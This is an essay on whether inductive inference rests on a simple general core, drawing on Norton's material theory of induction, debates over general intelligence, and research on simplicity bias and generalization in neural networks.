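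In *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly*, Norton (2019) argues more generally that an induction's conclusion goes beyond its premises, so there is always some possible domain in which the induction fails. "Past winters were snowy, so future winters will be too" is a good inference in a stable climate but a bad one in a warming climate. Whether an inductive rule succeeds therefore depends on facts about the domain in which it is used.

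Like the no-free-lunch theorems, Norton's argument shows that an inductive rule works only if some fact about the world favours it. But a single fact could still favour the same rule in every real domain. To rule this out, Norton relies on the failure of past attempts to state such a fact. Solomonoff's followers have a more precise candidate than Mill's, which is that the processes we meet can be generated by short programs.

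### Simplicity as a stand-in for facts

Norton therefore also has to explain why preferring simple hypotheses works so often. He thinks scientists who appeal to simplicity are indirectly appealing to facts they already believe about the domain.

Suppose a straight line and a quadratic curve fit some data equally well, and a scientist chooses the line because it is simpler. Whether a relationship looks like a straight line depends on which variables she plots. If *y* = *x*², plotting *y* against *x* gives a curve, and plotting *y* against *x*² gives a straight line. Polynomials are also not always the simplest curves to try first. A biologist studying growth will try an exponential curve early on, even though writing it as a polynomial would take infinitely many terms. Norton argues that such choices are good when the variables and curves match the process that produced the data.

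A defender of program length can reply that exponentials and sine waves both have short programs, so nobody needs to write them as polynomials. This answers the example, but a few noisy points on a rising curve may fit an exponential and part of a sine wave about equally well. Program length then does little to decide between them, because both programs are short, and it helps much more to know that the points record a growing colony of bacteria.

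This view also helps explain why three appearances of a comet were enough for Halley's prediction, which Solomonoff's theorems could not explain. Halley also had Newton's theory of gravitation, under which a comet in an elliptical orbit has to come back, so he needed only to recognize the same orbit three times.

Newton had himself used accepted facts to narrow the possibilities. Norton describes how he tested force laws of the form 1/*r*ⁿ, where *r* is the distance from the sun. For a nearly circular orbit, the angle between a planet's nearest and farthest points is

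180° / √(3 − *n*)

If *n* = 2, the angle is exactly 180°, so the planet is nearest the sun at the same place in every orbit. If *n* were 2.1, that place would shift by about 19° per orbit. Astronomers saw no such shift, so *n* had to be 2. Newton deduced this value after assuming a law of this form, so the inductive risk lay in the assumptions.

This explains how people learn so much from so little once they have a good theory. It doesn't yet explain how they get the theory, since Newton's laws themselves rest on induction.

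### The regress

If every induction needs a licensing fact, and people learn that fact by induction, they seem to need a second licensing fact, then a third, and so on. Norton's first reply was that this regress is a normal part of science. *A Material Solution to the Problem of Induction* (Norton 2009) traces it for bismuth. Chemists trust a measurement of bismuth because elements are uniform. They believe elements are uniform because all samples of an element have the same kind of atoms in the same arrangement. They believe that because of many investigations in chemistry and physics, each with its own supporting facts. By contrast, someone who defends one universal rule of induction with another, and that one with a third, soon runs out of plausible rules.

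John Worrall and Thomas Kelly pressed Norton on where the chain of inductions begins. Kelly imagined a person who knows only what she has observed and what follows from it by deduction. None of this knowledge is general enough to license her first induction, so on Norton's theory she could never start. Norton later said his original analysis had been "too hasty" and that the two critics were right to press him.

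He now has two replies. One is that there was probably never a first induction, because human reasoning developed gradually out of guesses, habits and hearsay. The other is that scientists can adopt a licensing fact as a provisional hypothesis, but must find independent support for it later. Norton (2025), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, compares a science to an arch, which builders hold up with scaffolding until the stones can support each other. Copernicus's assumption that the planets go round the sun later gained independent support. Ancient astronomers calculated the distances of the planets by assuming that the spheres carrying them were packed tightly together, but that assumption never gained such support, so the calculations failed.

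Norton says that claims in a mature science support one another in circles, and that this is harmless. Archaeologists use radiocarbon dating to check dates from historical records, and they use historical records to calibrate radiocarbon dating. If such a circle led to a contradiction or didn't settle the question, scientists would revise their assumptions or look for more evidence.

Norton's arch is a convincing picture of how the claims of an established science support one another. But the method of building it looks general, since people in every science propose a hypothesis, seek independent support and drop the hypothesis if none appears. Norton can say that what counts as support is local, but then he has to explain why the same procedure works so widely. The procedure also doesn't determine which hypothesis to try first. A scientist who started with the hypothesis that emeralds are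 "grue" would need some reason other than the observed emeralds to give it up.

### Learning which facts to rely on

A general learner may be able to discover by itself the facts that license inductions. *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models* (Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum, 2007) describes one such learner, using another of Goodman's examples. In the example, there are many bags of black and white marbles. One black marble from a new bag is good evidence that the rest of that bag is black if every bag opened so far was all one color, but weak evidence if the earlier bags were mixed.

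Their model describes a stack by two numbers. β is the overall proportion of black marbles, and α is small when each bag tends to contain a single colour. After one black marble from a new bag, the probability that the next one is black is

(1 + αβ) / (1 + α)

If half of all the marbles are black, the chance that a second marble from a bag matches the first is about 95% when α is 0.1 and about 55% when α is 10. The learner works out likely values of α and β from the bags it has already seen. After ten all-white and ten all-black bags, it needed only one marble from a new bag to predict the rest. A standard Bayesian learner with fixed values of α and β learned nothing about the new bag from the first twenty.

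Bismuth and wax differ in the same way, if we replace bags with substances and colours with melting points. The learner can find out that samples of an element have the same melting point, and then generalize from one sample. It uses the same rule for elements, waxes and marbles, and only what it has learned about each is local.

This is a serious problem for the claim that no universal rule underlies local inferences, though the model starts with some help. Its data include which bag each marble came from, whereas chemists had to discover which substances were elements. The model also starts with a prior over α, although Kemp and colleagues report that changing this prior has little effect on the general pattern of its predictions. They suggest adding more levels, each learning the assumptions of the one below, until the top level is simple or general enough to be plausibly innate. If that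 worked for every domain, the top level would be a simple core. Norton could still call it a factual assumption about the world, but it would no longer be local.

### Heuristics that fit their environment

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues study *heuristics*, simple rules that ignore much of the available information. They hold that a heuristic is rational when it suits the environment where people use it, a view known as *ecological rationality*. On this view, a mind needs a collection of heuristics and a sense of when to use each one.

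In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) tested a rule that forecasts flu from a single number. The *recency heuristic* predicts that the share of US doctor visits related to flu will be the same this week as in the latest weekly report. They compared it with Google Flu Trends, whose engineers had originally chosen 45 variables from 50 million search queries. Google's model did well on data from 2007 and 2008 but missed the swine flu outbreak of 2009. The engineers made it more complex, and it then overestimated flu visits in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013.

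From March 2007 to August 2015, the heuristic was wrong by 0.20 percentage points on average, and Google's model by 0.38. Katsikopoulos and colleagues attribute this partly to how fast conditions changed. Google's model was trained on years in which flu came in winter, so it was poorly suited to predicting a summer outbreak. The heuristic used only the latest report, so it adjusted within a week or so. Another simple rule, which repeated the figure from the same season a year earlier, had an average error of 0.73 points. The two rules are about equally short, so their simplicity cannot explain why one did so much better.

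Having no adjustable numbers gave little or no advantage, however. A regression with two adjustable numbers, using the same weekly figure, did as well as the heuristic. When the researchers used the first published version of each report instead of the final one, the regression did slightly better, with an error of 0.24 points compared with the heuristic's 0.27. Google's error was 0.42. Most of the benefit seems to have come from using the latest official figure.

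The same researchers describe a rule managers use, which predicts that a customer will buy again if they have bought something in the past nine months. In an earlier study, this rule was wrong for 23% of an airline's customers and 17% of a clothing firm's, while a standard statistical model was wrong for 27% and 25%. The two methods tied for an online CD shop.

Such results are good evidence that a small rule can beat a sophisticated one in the right setting, but weaker evidence against a simple core, because someone still has to choose the rule. The airline's managers could draw on what they knew about their customers. A newcomer could use cross-validation, but that is a general method that works the same way for flu, flights and clothes.

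### Does general intelligence exist?

In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet argued that general intelligence does not exist, and that the no-free-lunch theorem proves this. He added that every intelligent system we know is highly specialized. An octopus's intelligence, for example, is specialized in being an octopus, and a human brain in an octopus's body would probably not survive for long.

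In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written on behalf of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky accepted the theorem but argued that it doesn't matter here because the real world is a tiny, highly ordered part of the space of possible worlds.

He then ranked four ways of predicting coin tosses from least to most general:

1. Always give heads a 73% chance. This is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias.
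2. Use Laplace's rule, which learns any fixed bias from the tosses.
3. Use a human, who can also notice that the tosses repeat a pattern such as heads, tails, tails.
4. Use Solomonoff's method, which can learn any pattern with a short program.

Generality is only a small disadvantage in this example. Laplace's rule catches up with the first method after a couple of hundred tosses, and unlike the first method it also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time. Yudkowsky said that, on the same scale, humans are more general than octopuses. Humans can walk on the Moon because it has enough in common with the Earth for induction to keep working there. He granted that the part of the human brain that controls movement might be too specialized to control an octopus's body. But people using all their intelligence have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, and he expected that they could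 learn to steer an octopus-like robot too.

Yudkowsky is right that the theorem does not rule out general intelligence in our world. His ranking also gives "more general" a clear meaning. But the ranking doesn't show that humans rank third because of one compact principle. They might instead have a very large number of pattern detectors, which would make them general without giving them a simple core.

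In December 2025, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave Meta, had much the same argument with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports the exchange. LeCun said on a podcast that humans seem general only to themselves. His example was chess, which he said people play badly compared with machines because they cannot hold enough possible moves in memory.

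Hassabis replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that any finite system has to specialize somewhat in the problems it meets. But he considered a system general if its architecture could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thought that brains and large AI models approximately meet this standard. He also found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, science and the Boeing 747.

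The point about architecture is the weaker part of this reply, because a system that can represent every pattern may still be unable to find the right one in reasonable time. An ordinary laptop can run any program that fits in its memory, but it learns nothing until someone gives it a learning program. The invention of chess and aircraft is better evidence, because people did it with limited time and memory.

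### Specialists and fast learners

Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out a fuller version of his position in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that AI research should give up generality as a goal. Any system has limited energy and computing power, so one that spreads them over many tasks will usually do worse than one that concentrates on a few. Training a network on several tasks can help if the tasks share a structure, but learning one task can also make the network worse at another, which is called *negative transfer*. Their main example of successful specialization is AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They think an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry is unlikely to beat a specialist at either task.

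They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" in place of general intelligence. Such a system could learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. They would measure this intelligence by how quickly the system learns new tasks. They do not specify what makes a task useful.

This goal seems to reintroduce much of what they reject. A system that learns each new task quickly must carry something from one task to the next, whether that is knowledge of the world or a way of learning. If the range of tasks is as wide as they want, this shared part would be sufficient and attainable in the sense that a simple core requires. The system would be using a general way of learning to acquire specialized skills.

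But the shared part need not be compact. Goldfeder and colleagues say that fast adaptation needs strong assumptions about the world. They expect it to come from *self-supervised learning*, in which a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, and from *world models*, which let a system simulate the results of its actions. They also describe the brain as a system of systems, and doubt that any single system could adapt as humans do. If they are right, adaptability depends on many parts, perhaps too many to describe briefly. So their argument is better evidence against a compact core than against a general ability to learn.

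In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning by trial and error, argued that general methods that make use of more computation have repeatedly overtaken AI systems with hand-built knowledge of a domain. In Go, for example, DeepMind's first champion program, AlphaGo, began by learning from a large collection of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, had a simpler design, used no human games, and surpassed human players after three days of playing against itself.

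Goldfeder and colleagues accept Sutton's lesson but distinguish domain knowledge from specialization. They say that engineers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that folds them, but that the system will still benefit from working only on proteins. DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, fits this description. It used one training method for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game.

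Sutton's lesson counts against the view that human experts must supply the facts about each domain, because a general method with enough data and computation can find many of those facts by itself. This is easiest where data are plentiful, as in a game that a program can play against itself millions of times. Halley could not generate data about the solar system in this way, so he needed Newton's theory.

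AlphaGo Zero also started with assumptions. Its designers gave it the rules of Go, a procedure for searching through possible moves, and a type of network that treats a pattern of stones in much the same way wherever it appears on the board. That type of network suits Go, as well as many kinds of image.

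## Whether neural networks favour simple functions, and whether that explains their success

DeepMind's engineers deliberately chose AlphaGo Zero's type of network, but neural networks may also have an inductive bias that nobody designed. Many researchers think networks tend to learn simple functions, where a function is a rule that assigns an output to every input. If this *simplicity bias* exists and explains why networks learn well in so many fields, then networks already follow a rough version of "prefer short explanations", even though no computer can follow Solomonoff's version exactly.

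The current debate grew out of an experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, reported in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. They replaced the label of every training photograph with a random one, then trained standard networks on the result without changing any settings. The networks learned the random labels perfectly. On new photographs they were wrong 90% of the time, the same rate as random guessing among ten classes. Yet the same kinds of network, trained on the true labels, classified new photographs well.

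The training set has 50,000 photographs, and recording a random choice among ten classes takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so the networks had stored about 166,000 bits of meaningless labels. They had enough capacity to memorize the true labels in the same way, which would not have helped them classify new photographs.

Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*, explain why this was a puzzle for the standard theory of learning. The theory guarantees good generalization for a learner that can fit only a limited range of patterns, but a network that can fit random labels can fit almost anything. The theory also gives guarantees for learners that use *regularization*, which means giving up some fit to the data for simplicity. But when Zhang and colleagues switched off the usual forms of regularization, the networks did only slightly worse on new photographs.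 Sterkenburg and his co-authors call it *benign interpolation* when a network fits every training case exactly and still predicts new cases well.

### Drawing networks at random

The *parameters* of a network are its adjustable internal numbers, and each setting of them makes the network compute some function. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, asked which functions turn up when someone sets the parameters at random, before any training. They found that a function's probability falls exponentially as its complexity rises:

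P(*f*) ≲ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are constants, and K(*f*) is an estimate of the function's Kolmogorov complexity. They tested this on Boolean functions, which take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no answer, like the forager's rules about mushrooms. With seven inputs there are 2⁷ = 128 cases and 2¹²⁸ ≈ 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions. They estimated each function's complexity by writing out its 128 answers as a string and applying a standard compression method, which shrinks the string for "always yes" to almost nothing but barely shrinks a string of coin tosses.

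This result left open whether the bias made networks generalize, because nobody could change the bias much. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) found a way to change it in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* Every unit in a network passes its input through a fixed curve, its *activation function*. With an S-shaped curve called tanh, the bias gets weaker as the random parameters are drawn from a wider range. They measured this by drawing 100 million random parameter settings for a ten-layer network. They then trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 cases until the networks made no errors, and tested them on the other 64.

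About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any given set of 64 cases, and a learner that picked one of them at random did no better than chance. The strongly biased networks did well when the target function was simple, and the weakly biased ones did much worse. Neither did well on very complex targets.

Mingard and colleagues estimated that even the weakly biased networks gave the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times the average probability. This was not enough to make a simple function the likely result, because the number of functions roughly doubles with every extra bit of complexity. If each function of complexity K has a probability near 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and every level of complexity gets about the same total probability. Suppose the bias were slightly weaker, say 2^(−0.8K). The total weight at level K would then be 2ᴷ × 2^(−0.8K) = 2^(0.2K), so functions of complexity 100 would together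 be 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times as likely as functions of complexity 20. The network would nearly always produce a complicated function, although each simple function would still be far more likely than each complicated one.

So a weak bias towards simple functions does not help much. Networks that generalize have a bias close to the exponential one in Solomonoff's prior. Mingard and colleagues note this resemblance but leave open whether it is more than superficial.

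Widening the range of the parameters could also have changed how well the networks trained, which might have caused the errors. Mingard and colleagues answer this objection well for Boolean functions. They calculated how complex the trained networks' functions should be using only the weights from random draws and the fit of functions at each level of complexity. The calculation closely matched the results of training, so most of the bias seems to be present before training starts. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, cites a more extreme demonstration, in which researchers drew parameters at random until a network fit its data, and that network generalized about as well as a trained one.

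Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 images of handwritten digits and on 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. As before, weakening the bias led to more errors on new images. When they corrupted a quarter or half of the digit labels, which makes the target more complex, the strongly biased networks lost much of their advantage. They could not repeat the full calculation on problems of this size. They also claim to explain only why large networks generalize at all, not why some designs generalize better than others.

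### Tables and number sequences

A bias that helps with digits and photographs might be specific to images. Goldblum and colleagues tested this by giving image networks data that were not images. They took tables of data such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, and turned each row into a grey image with one pixel for each column. The networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related, but the arrangement of pixels in these images was meaningless.

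The networks predicted well anyway. A mathematical bound based only on a network's training error and compressed size came close to the actual error on new cases, so Goldblum and colleagues attribute nearly all of this success to simplicity bias. The experiment is good evidence that an image network has a bias useful beyond images, but not that knowledge carried over between subjects, because the researchers trained a new network for each table.

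They also tested GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on number sequences generated by formulas built from addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position *i* in the sequence. For example, the formula (2 + *i*) × *i* gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 gave to a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, and larger versions of the model gave simple sequences more probability than smaller versions did.

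GPT-3 had already trained on a huge amount of human text, in which simple sequences are common. To separate the effect of training from that of design, Goldblum and colleagues generated 100-bit sequences with untrained and trained versions of GPT-2, an earlier model. They measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated.

| Source of the sequences | Average complexity |
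|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 98.36 |
| Untrained GPT-2, smallest version | 98.00 |
| Untrained GPT-2, largest version | 98.00 |
| Trained GPT-2, smallest version | 60.81 |
| Trained GPT-2, largest version | 46.34 |

With 100,000 sequences from each source, chance cannot explain the difference between the untrained models and the coin. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that even untrained language models favour simplicity. But the difference is less than 0.4%, whereas training lowered the average by 38% in the smallest model and 53% in the largest. In this test, the models got nearly all their preference for simple sequences from the data. Repetition is also a narrow kind of simplicity, and language models are known for repeating themselves.

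This fits a learner that acquires its assumptions, like the one Kemp and colleagues trained on bags of marbles, better than one with its assumptions built in. The first kind of learner could still have a simple core, but it would have learned part of its simplicity bias, so that bias could not fully explain how the learning got started.

### A compact rule inside a network

Researchers have found a short rule inside at least one neural network. Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2022 that small networks trained on arithmetic puzzles sometimes began to generalize long after they had memorized their training examples. They called this *grokking*. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out the short rule that one such network was using.

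The network had to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after dividing by 113, which is called addition modulo 113. For instance, 100 + 50 gives 37. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums, or about 3,800. It soon got all the training sums right but still got nearly all the others wrong. After thousands more passes through the same examples, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to almost 100%.

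The network had learned to add by rotation, as on a clock with 113 hours. It works in three steps.

1. It turns each input into an angle by multiplying it by *w* = 2π*k*/113, for some whole number *k*, and represents the angle by its sine and cosine.
2. It combines the two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct remainder.

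With *k* = 1, an answer that is off by one still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for several values of *k*, and only the correct answer scores highly on all of them.

Recording the training answers separately would take about 6.8 bits each, or 26,000 bits in total, whereas the rotation rule is short and covers all 12,769 sums. Nanda and colleagues trained the network with *weight decay*, a form of regularization that keeps shrinking the parameters. They found that the parts of the network that carry out the rule grew gradually while accuracy on unseen sums was still poor. Accuracy jumped when weight decay removed the memorized answers, which the rule had made redundant.

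So a general pressure for economy, with no hint about trigonometry or remainders, can lead gradient descent to a compact rule that works on new cases. But this example is favourable, because an exact rule exists and the engineers supplied the pressure. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues later found that slightly different networks can learn a different procedure for the same task, so which rule is easiest to find depends on the network's design.

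### How the bias depends on design

Damien Teney and colleagues have traced much of the bias to the activation function. Most modern networks use ReLU or a close variant. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. In a 2024 paper, they found that random ReLU networks compute simple functions across a wide range of parameter sizes, while networks with some other activation functions compute more complicated functions as the parameters grow. Mingard and colleagues likewise found that widening the range of the parameters barely changed the bias of ReLU networks.

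The following year, Teney and colleagues used a computer search to find the best activation function for each task. For image classification, the search found activation functions almost identical to the standard ones. For tabular data, some regression problems and the kind of arithmetic that produces grokking, it found ones that did better than the standard ones by making the network favour more complex functions. They concluded that the simplicity bias of ReLU networks "is not universally useful".

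This weakens the idea that one bias is best everywhere, but it is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' results on tables. A network can do well on a table because it favours simple functions, and a network with a different bias can do even better. This also suggests how the choice of language, which Solomonoff's rule leaves open, is made in practice. A neural network's design determines which functions count as simple. Engineers arrived at today's designs by trying many on real problems, so those designs already contain some knowledge about which patterns are common.

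A defender of one general method can reply that the choice of design can itself be automatic. Goldblum and colleagues consider choosing among 100 million designs by cross-validation, with 20,000 cases held back. With 99% probability, the chosen network's true error exceeds its error on those cases by at most

√((ln 10⁸ + ln 100) / 40,000) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percentage points. This is a strong reply in principle, because it needs no expert in any field. In practice nobody could afford to train 100 million networks, so people still have to narrow the choice.

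### When the simple function is the wrong one

Harshay Shah and colleagues showed in 2020 that a preference for simplicity can make a network ignore useful information. They trained networks on pictures that each combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck. One digit always appeared with cars and the other with trucks, so either half of the picture was enough to find the label. When they replaced the digits with random ones, the networks' accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Replacing the photographs in the same way made almost no difference. The networks had learned to use only the digits, which are much easier to tell apart than the vehicles.

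Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use minimum description length to predict when a network will take such a shortcut. If describing a function takes L bits and each label then takes *c* more bits to encode, the total for *N* training cases is L + *cN*. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label, while the intended function takes 2,000 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut then gives the shorter total until

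*N* = (2,000 − 100) / (0.5 − 0.1) = 4,750

With more cases than that, the intended function wins.

Marty and colleagues tested the idea by training networks to decide whether a handwritten digit was smaller or larger than 5. The colour of the digit was an easy but unreliable clue. Each picture also had a small watermark. In some tests the watermarks were very informative about the training labels, but a network had to memorize many separate patterns to use them. Marty and colleagues estimated the description length of each strategy with prequential codes, which measure how quickly a network can learn it. From these lengths they predicted how much data networks would need before switching from one strategy to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

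As the theory predicts, networks relied on colour when they had little data and switched to the shape of the digit when they had more. In the tests with informative watermarks, still more data made them switch from shape to the watermarks. The preference for simple functions therefore kept the networks from learning the intended function when they had little data, and from learning a worse one when they had a moderate amount. Real networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change, and the pictures were artificial, with clues that researchers could separate neatly. Even so, predicting the switching points in advance is much stronger evidence for the compression account than explaining shortcuts afterwards.

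These experiments also show that the simplest function that fits the training data may not be the one people intended. Nothing in the data indicates that a digit's shape matters more than its colour. A preference for short descriptions helps with the intended task only if the intended function has the shortest description of those that fit the data.

### A bound for compressible networks

Wilson thinks that benign interpolation was never mysterious. He reproduces it with a polynomial that contains powers of *x* up to 150, where the learner minimizes

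misfit to the data + Σ γʲ*w*ⱼ²

Here *w*ⱼ is the number multiplying *x*ʲ, and γ is greater than 1, so the same coefficient adds more to the penalty on a higher power. If γ is 2, a coefficient of 1 adds 2 to the penalty for *x* and 1,024 for *x*¹⁰. When the points lie on a straight line, the learner fits a straight line. When they are random noise, it uses the high powers to fit them all. Wilson's recipe for a general learner is to allow every function but add a *soft* preference for simple ones.

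His argument that this works rests on a bound that has been in textbooks for years. Let R(*h*) be the true error rate of a hypothesis *h*, such as a trained network, on new cases from the same source as its *n* training cases. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

R(*h*) ≤ training error + √((K(*h*) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*)

The proof is short.

1. For a single hypothesis chosen in advance, the probability that its training error is too low by more than *t* is at most e^(−2*nt*²).
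2. Give each hypothesis a prior weight P(*h*), with the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of δP(*h*). The probability that any hypothesis fails is then at most δ.
3. Setting e^(−2*nt*²) equal to δP(*h*) gives *t* = √((ln(1/P(*h*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*).
4. With the weights 2^(−K(*h*)), ln(1/P(*h*)) is K(*h*) ln 2.

The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. Nobody can calculate K(*h*), but the size of a compressed file containing the network can replace it, because K(*h*) is at most slightly larger than that size. For 50,000 training cases, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the bound gives the following results.

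| Shortest description of the network | Limit on its true error |
|---|---|
| 1,000 bits | 8.3% |
| 10,000 bits | 26.3% |
| 100,000 bits | 83.3% |
| 166,000 bits | 107% |

The last row is the network that memorized random CIFAR-10 labels. It almost certainly has no shorter description, because random labels are incompressible. Its bound is above 100%, which guarantees nothing. The bound can therefore distinguish a network that has learned something from one that has memorized noise, even if the two have the same design. The older measures could not, because they depended only on what a network could fit.

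Wilson reports that Sanae Lotfi and colleagues used a bound of this type to show that a network with millions of parameters had an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. They fitted the prior to part of the training data to get that figure. With a prior fixed in advance, the bound was about 58%, still much better than guessing. *PAC-Bayes* bounds, a related family, can be tighter because they apply to a whole region of parameter settings. If the settings that work make up a thousandth of the prior, specifying that region takes only about 10 bits, no matter how many one exact setting would take.

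Wilson also argues that larger networks generalize better partly because they end up more compressible. As engineers enlarge a network, its error on new cases sometimes falls, rises, and then falls again once the network is big enough to fit all its training data. He attributes the second fall to the growing share of parameter settings that fit the data and have short descriptions. He says it is still an open question why larger networks have a stronger bias toward such settings.

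The bound explains much less when the labels contain errors. Suppose there are two classes and a random 10% of the labels are wrong. Recording which ones are wrong takes about 0.47 bits per case, so a network that fits every label exactly has a description of at least about 0.47*n* bits. The second term of the bound is then at least √(0.47 × 0.693 / 2) ≈ 0.40, no matter how large *n* is. A network might come fairly close to 10% error on such labels, which is the lowest any learner could achieve, but the bound could never guarantee an error below about 40%. Wilson points out that a closely related measure does get worse as researchers corrupt more labels, as it should. But for networks that fit noisy data perfectly, the bound can be far above the true error.

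### What the word "simple" explains

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that explanations like Wilson's use "simple" in a new sense. In classical learning theory, simplicity is a property of a class of functions, and a class is simple if it can fit few patterns. The curves sin(α*x*) have only one adjustable number, α, but they form an extremely complex class because, for any number of suitably placed points, one can choose α to match any labelling. A class of ten functions is simple even if each function has a very long formula. One can prove, without assuming that the world is simple, that a learner restricted to a simple class will have a training error close to its true error.

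In the newer explanations, an individual function is simple if it is smooth, has small parameters or has a short program. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem linking any of these properties to good generalization. They think calling these properties "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like a familiar methodological principle.

Wilson's bound applies to an individual network and depends on that network's complexity, so it seems to be the theorem they say is missing. But they argue in a footnote that bounds of this kind depend on a prior and are tight only if the functions that fit the data have short descriptions under that prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2026), Sterkenburg similarly argues that whoever assigns weights to classes of functions has already decided what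 counts as simple, and that the theory offers equally valid guarantees for other weights.

The bound closes part of the gap. If a trained network has low training error and compresses to a small file, it will very probably do well on new cases from the same source. This holds even if the world is complicated, and it explains why people can trust that particular network.

But, as with Solomonoff's theorems, the proof would work just as well with weights unrelated to simplicity. If someone assigned a 20-bit code to an enormous, irregular function before seeing any data, and the function then fitted all 50,000 training cases, the bound would limit its true error to 1.3%. Any function with a short code gets a tight bound in this way, and only a few functions can have short codes, so the result is closer to the classical theorem about small classes than its wording suggests.

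The bound also does not explain why any function with a short description fits real photographs. If none did, Wilson's recipe would still be valid, but the networks it produced would have no useful guarantee. His explanation of deep learning therefore needs a further empirical premise, taken from Goldblum and colleagues, that real data tend to have short descriptions in roughly the language that networks favour. The experiments on tables support this premise, as does the success of similar networks with images, text and sound.

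Sterkenburg and colleagues describe several ways to defend such a premise. One is to claim that the world itself is simple, but they think this is too general to explain much. Another is to point to how people collect and organize data, which may make simple patterns easier to find. A third is to look for structure in one domain at a time. They cite Robert Batterman and James Woodward, who argue that networks succeed with photographs because natural images have specific statistical regularities that networks are good at exploiting.

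The evidence does not show that every domain needs its own explanation of this kind, which would make simplicity bias a name for many local assumptions, much as Norton says of simplicity in science. An image network that predicts airline delays cannot be relying only on the statistics of photographs. But Teney and colleagues' results show that the best bias for photographs is not the best for tables, so the shared assumption seems real and useful but not enough for the best performance in every domain.

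## Whether learned ability carries over to new domains

The image networks that handled airline data were each trained from scratch, so only their design and training procedure carried over from photographs. Deep learning therefore offers two candidates for a simple core. One is the *learning procedure*, meaning the network's design and the code that trains it. The other is a *learned method*, a general way of reasoning that the network develops during training and that also works on subjects missing from the training data.

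The learning procedure is fairly compact. Andrej Karpathy's nanoGPT, a program that trains small language models, defines the network in about 300 lines of code and trains it in about 300 more, though it relies on large software libraries for the arithmetic. Similar procedures work for text, images and sound, but they usually need a lot of data from each new domain.

A good learning procedure doesn't always produce a general learned method. AlphaZero's network for chess, for example, could not play Go. A learned method could also be general without being compact, if a trained network reasoned well about almost anything but took billions of numbers to describe. Yudkowsky's argument depends on the learned method, because it concerns what a trained system can do far from its training data.

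### Training networks on random programs

In *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried to train networks to match the predictions of Solomonoff's prior. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and kept at most 256 symbols of its output. The networks had to predict each symbol from the earlier ones without seeing the program. The researchers trained them on 64 million sequences.

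In theory, a network trained to predict the output of many programs should be able to predict well in new domains. Many programs could have printed the symbols so far, and the network minimizes its average log loss by averaging the probabilities those programs give the next symbol, weighted by how often each program comes up in training. Solomonoff's method makes the same prediction, except that it doesn't limit the programs' length, running time or output. But the proof assumes endless data, a network that can represent the answer, and training that finds it.

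Larger networks generally had lower regret. Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on a simpler family of random sources, for which mathematicians know the best possible predictor. The largest Transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) matched that predictor. This is good evidence that a network can learn to weigh many hypotheses at once, at least when the hypotheses are simple and come from the family it trained on.

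The results on transfer were weaker. After training networks on random programs, the researchers tested them on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing a string. The Transformers showed only "a small increase in accuracy". They also did badly on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times the length they had trained on, whereas Solomonoff's method has no such limit.

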